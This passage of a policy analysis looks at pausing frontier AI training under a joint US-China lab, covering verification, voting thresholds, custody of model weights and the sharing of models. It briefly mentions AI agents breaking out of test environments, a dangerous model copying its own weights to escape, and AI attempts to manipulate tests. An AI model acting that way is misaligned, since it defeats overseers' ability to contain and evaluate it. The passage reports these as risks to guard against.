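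An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai takes the conditions for a pause more seriously than Global Times does. It interprets Anthropic's idea as a collective pause, in which well-resourced labs in several countries would stop together under effective verification, and infers that the US and China would both have to take part. On that reading, a pause should do little to change the gap between the two countries, because their labs would stop at the same time.

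### A plan that lets others catch up

The AI Futures Project would go much further than Amodei and deliberately give up the American lead. Its *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing capacity. The group thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the delay.

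Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In the scenario, American analysts keep warning that China would carry on if the US slowed down alone, and the US government seeks an agreement because it cannot control the danger while the race continues. According to Gan, the two countries make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

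Public research removes the Chinese objection, because no state stays behind for long. It also makes the agreement harder to enforce. If the follower in Gan's main example had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from secretly resuming work would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Once the two are equally capable, the agreement holds only if a state that cheated would need a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage.

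A longer pause makes the problem worse, because a secret project would advance faster the later it started. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but Plan A's pause would last 60 months. These figures rest on invented payoffs for each country, and joint safety research would keep the agreement worthwhile for longer, but they show that helping a rival catch up doesn't by itself make a long halt stable.

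Among the group's other plans, Plan B would sabotage Chinese AI, Plan C would spend some of the American lead on safety, Plan D would race at full speed and Plan S would stop AI development indefinitely. Plan C, which is close to Amodei's position, should narrow that lead, while Plan S would freeze it if everyone complied. According to the Japanese site Timewell, the group gives Plan A a 3 to 15% chance and considers Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50%.

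Perhaps because a deal with China is so unlikely, the group has since published tentative proposals for regulation inside the US. In its example, as Gan describes it, the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it, which would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan models this regime as a 12-month pause. The follower would also need 12 months to catch a halted leader, so the US would use up almost its entire lead.

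Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a domestic monthly limit on risk makes the leader safer but raises the risk to the world. The limit slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up with very capable but less carefully developed models. A late halt of a joint lab could have the same effect if national programmes kept running.

### What might change the answers

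The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to American containment, but he thinks the position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

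He leaves open whether China would gain ground while American companies slow down or face similar trade-offs over safety within months. The second possibility is missing from the table, where a Chinese programme works at a constant pace unless someone makes it stop. If Chinese AI agents began breaking out of their test environments, as American ones did, Chinese developers might slow down voluntarily. But a follower that can wait for the leader's safety research might need to slow down less.

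Leicht thinks the US government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between companies and turn their agreement into rules. He saw little sign of this in September, with Trump uninterested and Congress unlikely to act in time. He also warns that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to join. The same would be true if a joint lab halted while one frontier company kept training.

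The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was a little more hopeful, advising readers not to rule out the two leaders doing so. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. Around Xi's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not itself slow AI development, but it could help a leading state judge whether a rival's alarm was sincere.

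Some analysts doubt that China is racing towards the same goal as the US. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the claim that China would carry on and win if the US slowed down. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, China has less reason to try to catch up by seeking a halt of frontier training. It would also lose less from a halt, because it could keep improving the AI it cares about most while the joint lab's training was paused.

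### Reading the statements as votes

Public statements are weak evidence of how a government would vote, partly because many of the speakers benefit from what they recommend. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His concern may still be sincere, but common limits on progress would help a company in first place stay there. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too, since any company that wants less regulation can use fear of China as an argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some Americans believe their own warnings about China, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

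The Chinese evidence is thinner. A state newspaper chose the three experts it quoted, who work on telecoms and trade. Their comments may reflect what the government wants foreigners to hear, but they don't show what its leaders would accept in a negotiation. The Foreign Ministry's reply, as Qi quotes it, condemned fearmongering and vicious competition and called for joint governance, but mentioned no terms on which China would slow down.

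China's hostility to a slowdown does not show that it would oppose halting a joint lab. If only American companies slowed down, China would benefit whatever it said, and rejecting the idea in public lets it avoid pressure to slow down too. With the same aims, it might vote to halt a joint lab if its own programme could continue.

The warnings could also become self-fulfilling if repeated often enough. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race narrative may misrepresent China's priorities and is already damaging international cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative becomes widely accepted, even if it isn't racing now. A joint lab could suffer in the same way if a trailing member expanded its own programme because it saw the leader holding back its best researchers.

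Actions that require a government to give something up would be better evidence of its motives. If China stopped a promising national training run after an accident, without any American concession, its later votes for a halt would be more credible. The US could offer to relax some chip controls in return for a halt that bound both countries, to show that it was not just protecting its lead.

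## Rules that would reduce the gain from a halt

Without special rules, the trailing member in the voting example could get a needless halt of 3.2 months, and gain 2.4 units from it, before the leader left. A joint lab could reduce that gain by slowing national programmes during a halt, limiting leaks, shortening halts or making it matter less which member is behind. But members seldom know at the time which halts are needless, so any rule that makes halting harder will sometimes delay a halt that the lab needs.

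### Halting national programmes as well

If national programmes stopped whenever the lab did, the gap between members would stay the same, and a needless halt would only deprive the trailing member of its share of the lab's output. The other members would need some way to check that its national programme had stopped.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most detailed plan for such checks. It proposes a worldwide halt that could last for decades, but a joint lab could use the same checks for a few months. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models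 is limited to 10^23 FLOP, which would stop a trailing state from using a halt to put its current models through large-scale reinforcement learning.

Members would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show what the chips were doing. If these checks could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

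Inspectors could check a data centre without reading everything it does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an audit in which the operator records what each chip did and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The site passes if the results match and the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could then still answer users' questions, but could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model. Most of the methods they describe need years of development, though letting inspectors into the buildings can often substitute for them.

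A short halt would end before the register was complete. In the draft's timetable, states register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This is a limited problem in a 60-day halt, because satellites can detect a site large enough to complete a big training run in that time. At the fairly optimistic chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites can reliably detect a site with more than about 10,000, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). In a year-long halt, about 3,200 would be enough, so inspectors would have to find smaller sites, which satellites might miss.

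A state could also divide a training run among several small sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. But many chips have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but has located the facilities that house only 15% of them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail first, while the monitoring of declared and newly made chips will keep working.

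*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a state could also use hidden chips for research, developing forbidden methods on a secret cluster and then using them in a larger, monitored training run. If a ban on large runs only halved the trailing programme's own research and did not affect spillover, a 60-day halt would still narrow the gap by 1.4 months, compared with 1.8 without the ban. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well, and has inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A lab whose halts were short could probably do without such limits.

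Governments could block these checks even if the technology worked. Under MIRI's draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Verification technology is also immature. The American think tank IFP counted barely 50 people working on it worldwide in 2026, and warned that governments that wanted an agreement now would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say that governments could, in about a year, introduce simpler checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks for export controls but think the same methods could also help to monitor international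 agreements.

The leading member would have its own objection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They do not explain how the US would lose its lead if everyone stopped, but it is probably because the agreement caps training well below the frontier, so other countries could train models up to the cap while the US could not exceed it. The leading member would give up much less of its lead in a 60-day halt.

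If the lab could not halt until every national programme was ready to stop, the main safety risk would be that it kept training a model that might be dangerous while it waited. It would be safer for the lab to stop at once and for national programmes to follow as inspectors reached them, but the trailing member would gain some ground in the meantime.

Members could shorten that delay by making a chip register a condition of joining. Barnett argues against waiting for the first alarm, because governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if chips spread too widely to track, if better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models, or if someone trains such a model and copies escape. Several of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse, and nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. He recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing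 ways to monitor them now, before deciding whether to restrain AI.

### Halts that expire

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body can lower the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council decides by consensus, so either the US or China could let the change lapse.

A joint lab could achieve something similar with two voting thresholds. In a hypothetical lab with ten members and one vote each, four votes would start a 60-day halt, and seven would be needed to renew it for another 60 days. A member that voted to start a halt could not do so again for a year unless tests confirmed the danger. This example does not come from any published proposal.

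In the running example, the trailing member gains 1.7 units from a needless 60-day halt and the leader loses 19.2, well below the 30 it would lose by leaving. The leader also has less reason to fear that the halt will be extended from two months to nine, because the four members that started it cannot extend it alone.

The limit on repeated requests would keep a trailing state from closing the gap completely through needless halts. One needless 60-day halt a year would eventually reduce the average gap from six months to four. Each halt uses up four of the ten members' votes for the year, so the members could start at most two unconfirmed halts, which would reduce the average gap to two months. If a single vote were enough, three trailing members could take turns and keep the lab idle for half the year, and the trailing programme would eventually catch up.

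Expiry would cut some justified halts short. A danger that took six months to fix would need two renewals. If each had an 80% chance of passing, the halt would last the full six months only 64% of the time. The leader and three allies could block any renewal, so they might just wait out the first 60 days. The limit on requests would also prevent a member that raised a false alarm in January from helping to start a justified halt in June, and members might save their votes for dangers they were sure of.

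### Independent confirmation of the danger

Members could better judge whether to renew a halt if the evidence came from someone other than the government that asked for it. In the earlier example, a leader that puts the chance of bad faith at 50% leaves, because its partner's vote raises its estimate of the danger to only 33% and it needs 59% to stay. If a panel of independent experts that confirms nine out of ten real dangers and one out of ten false alarms then tested the model and confirmed the danger, the leader's estimate would rise to 82% and it would stay. Even a panel that confirmed real dangers only three times as often as false alarms would raise the estimate just enough for the leader to stay.

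The panel would have to be sure it was testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip, which can show that the weights match those in training without revealing either side's secrets. They caution that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

Agreeing in advance on what counts as a danger would leave a trailing member less room to invent a pretext for a halt. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a list of warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. Each side would slow or pause specified work when the signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. IFP also favours thresholds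 that trigger a response, and one illustrative example is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. However, a list like this could not cover a danger that nobody had foreseen, and a leader that wanted to keep training could argue for thresholds so high that no model would reach them in time.

A rule that ended every halt the panel didn't confirm could restart training while the risk still justified a halt. The panel would miss one real danger in ten, and after a negative result the leader in the example would still see a 5% chance that the danger was real. If a tenth of real dangers led to catastrophe, the remaining risk of catastrophe would be about 0.5%. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than the delay, a risk of 0.1% is enough to justify a halt.

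So it would be safer to let the halt begin before the panel reports, and to use the panel's findings to set how many votes renewal needs. In the ten-member lab, five votes might be enough after a positive result, but seven would still be needed after a negative one. This too is an illustration, not a published proposal. Members would also need to agree on who appoints the experts, since a trailing member and a leader would each want people who shared its view of the risk.

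### Custody of the weights and the staff

Tighter control of the lab's models and researchers would reduce spillover. If it halved the spillover rate, a 60-day halt would narrow the gap by 1.4 months instead of 1.8.

Controls on the weights would have to begin long before the halt. Barnett explains that ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many intermediate versions. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. An order to delete a dangerous model could therefore give members false confidence. The lab would do better to log and guard every copy from the start of the training run.

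Locking the model away would also stop researchers from finding out what was wrong with it. The lab could keep one working copy at a secure site for safety tests and lock up the rest. According to IFP, RAND estimates that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at a larger scale. IFP warns that verification equipment can give attackers new ways in, so a site that inspectors can check thoroughly may be harder to protect from theft.

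Members could also agree not to recall their seconded researchers until training resumed. MIRI's draft cites a relevant precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which since 1994 has helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A joint lab could likewise pay its staff well enough to stay on for safety research during the halt. However, staff might hesitate to raise an alarm if they expected it to keep them from going home.

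### Penalties for leaving and a supervised restart

MIRI's draft strongly discourages leaving. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues concede that penalties do not always work. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

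Exit penalties alone would make bad-faith halts worse. Suppose fixing a danger takes six months and is worth 10 units to each member. The leader in the example would lose 43.6 units by complying, so it would leave if it would lose 30 by leaving, and stay if it would lose 45. But at 45 it would also tolerate a needless halt of about five months, up from 3.2. An expiry rule would solve this problem, because the trailing member could not extend a halt to five months without the votes to renew it. The penalty could then protect justified halts without rewarding needless ones. It is harder to say whether the US would join a lab it could not leave, or whether the others could enforce a penalty against the member with most of the chips.

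A supervised restart could cancel the trailing member's gain. In the example, its programme gains 1.8 months on the lab during a 60-day halt. Members could restore the original gap by requiring that member to stop all frontier work for the first 1.8 months after the lab resumed. This rule is another illustration, not a published proposal. Inspectors would have two months to prepare, so it might be practical where an immediate national halt was not. However, a member that had just caught up might refuse to stop. The rule would also discourage sincere members from raising the alarm, because they would lose as much time as dishonest ones.

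The restart could also depend on what members did during the halt. In one of Gan's examples, a pause remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or 25.5 months if both countries do matching safety research and can verify that the other is doing so. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A 60-day halt would end long before the 19-month limit, but a lab that called repeated halts would have to pay for monitoring permanently.

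### Sharing models with the trailing side

A trailing member would gain less from a halt if it already had the best model. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI website, Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that copying a model costs almost nothing and that one country's use of it does not prevent another's. A country that is behind can therefore catch up instantly if the leader shares. They argue that disarmament would mean giving up the enormous civilian benefits of AI, whereas sharing would keep them and end the race.

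They reject the simplest version, in which the US and China each promise to share their frontier models, because neither could trust the other not to develop a better model in secret and share an inferior one. They propose a joint lab that would stay ahead of every other developer, so that each country would know it had the best model available. The lab would merge leading American and Chinese companies, attract the best researchers from both countries and eventually own the world's largest stock of compute. It would adapt each model into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the compute for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

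Goldstein and Salib's plan would reduce the incentive to call a needless halt, although they do not discuss halts. In the running example, if sharing halved the value of catching up, a needless 60-day halt would leave the trailing member 0.2 units worse off.

The plan is weakest during a halt, because it depends on the joint lab remaining the best in the world. In the earlier example with two national programmes, the leading one overtakes the halted lab after a little over two months. After that, the trailing member would again have to wonder what its rival was hiding. Sharing would therefore work best if national programmes halted too, or if halts were short.

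Sharing could also make a dangerous model harder to contain. If each member received the weights, the lab could not take them back after discovering a flaw or confirm that members had deleted them. If members instead had online access, the lab could switch the model off, but the trailing member could lose access in a dispute and so would have reason to keep building its own model. The equal division of compute would also be hard to negotiate because the US regards its larger stock of chips as a source of leverage.

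IFP would instead extend the American lead. It estimates the lead at about eight months and thinks tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and distillation could, at best, increase it to more than two years. The US could then accept longer halts without fear of losing its position. But if China expected to fall two years behind, it would be less likely to join the lab, and if it did join, it would value each month of catching up more.

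### Combining the rules

Several imperfect rules together can reduce the gain from a halt as much as one strict rule. The table shows how different combinations would affect a needless 60-day halt in the running example. These combinations are illustrations, not published proposals.

| Rules in force, besides the 60-day limit | Gap narrows by | Trailing member's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 months | 1.7 |
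| Custody halves spillover | 1.4 months | 0.9 |
| Limits on national programmes halve the member's own research | 1.4 months | 0.8 |
| Both of these | 1.0 months | −0.1 |
| Sharing halves the value of catching up | 1.8 months | −0.2 |
| National programmes stop completely | None | −2.0 |

Halving both spillover and the trailing programme's own research removes the trailing state's incentive to use a halt to catch up, but halving only one does not. A joint lab could not have perfect inspections or perfect security, but it would not need them to achieve these reductions.

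The arrangement in the last row would discourage some honest warnings, even though it looks like the best protection. A trailing member that neither gains nor loses from a halt can vote according to how dangerous it thinks the model is. If it loses 2 units from a halt, it will keep quiet about any danger it considers smaller than that loss. Imposing the loss might still be right, because the leader would lose 10 units of output from the halt, and a trailing member that lost nothing would have little reason to consider this. But a lab that added an exit penalty, a long ban on repeated requests and a forced stop after the restart could make members afraid to report a danger.

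The timing of a demanding test also matters. Requiring it before a halt begins would let the lab keep training a suspect model while members argue. Requiring it only before a renewal avoids this and limits the work lost to a false alarm to 60 days. The test could also protect long halts. If a positive result guaranteed both renewals and a negative one ruled them out, the panel in the example would let 90% of justified six-month halts run their full length, compared with 64% under the earlier assumption about renewal votes. The other 10% would end after 60 days even though the danger remained.
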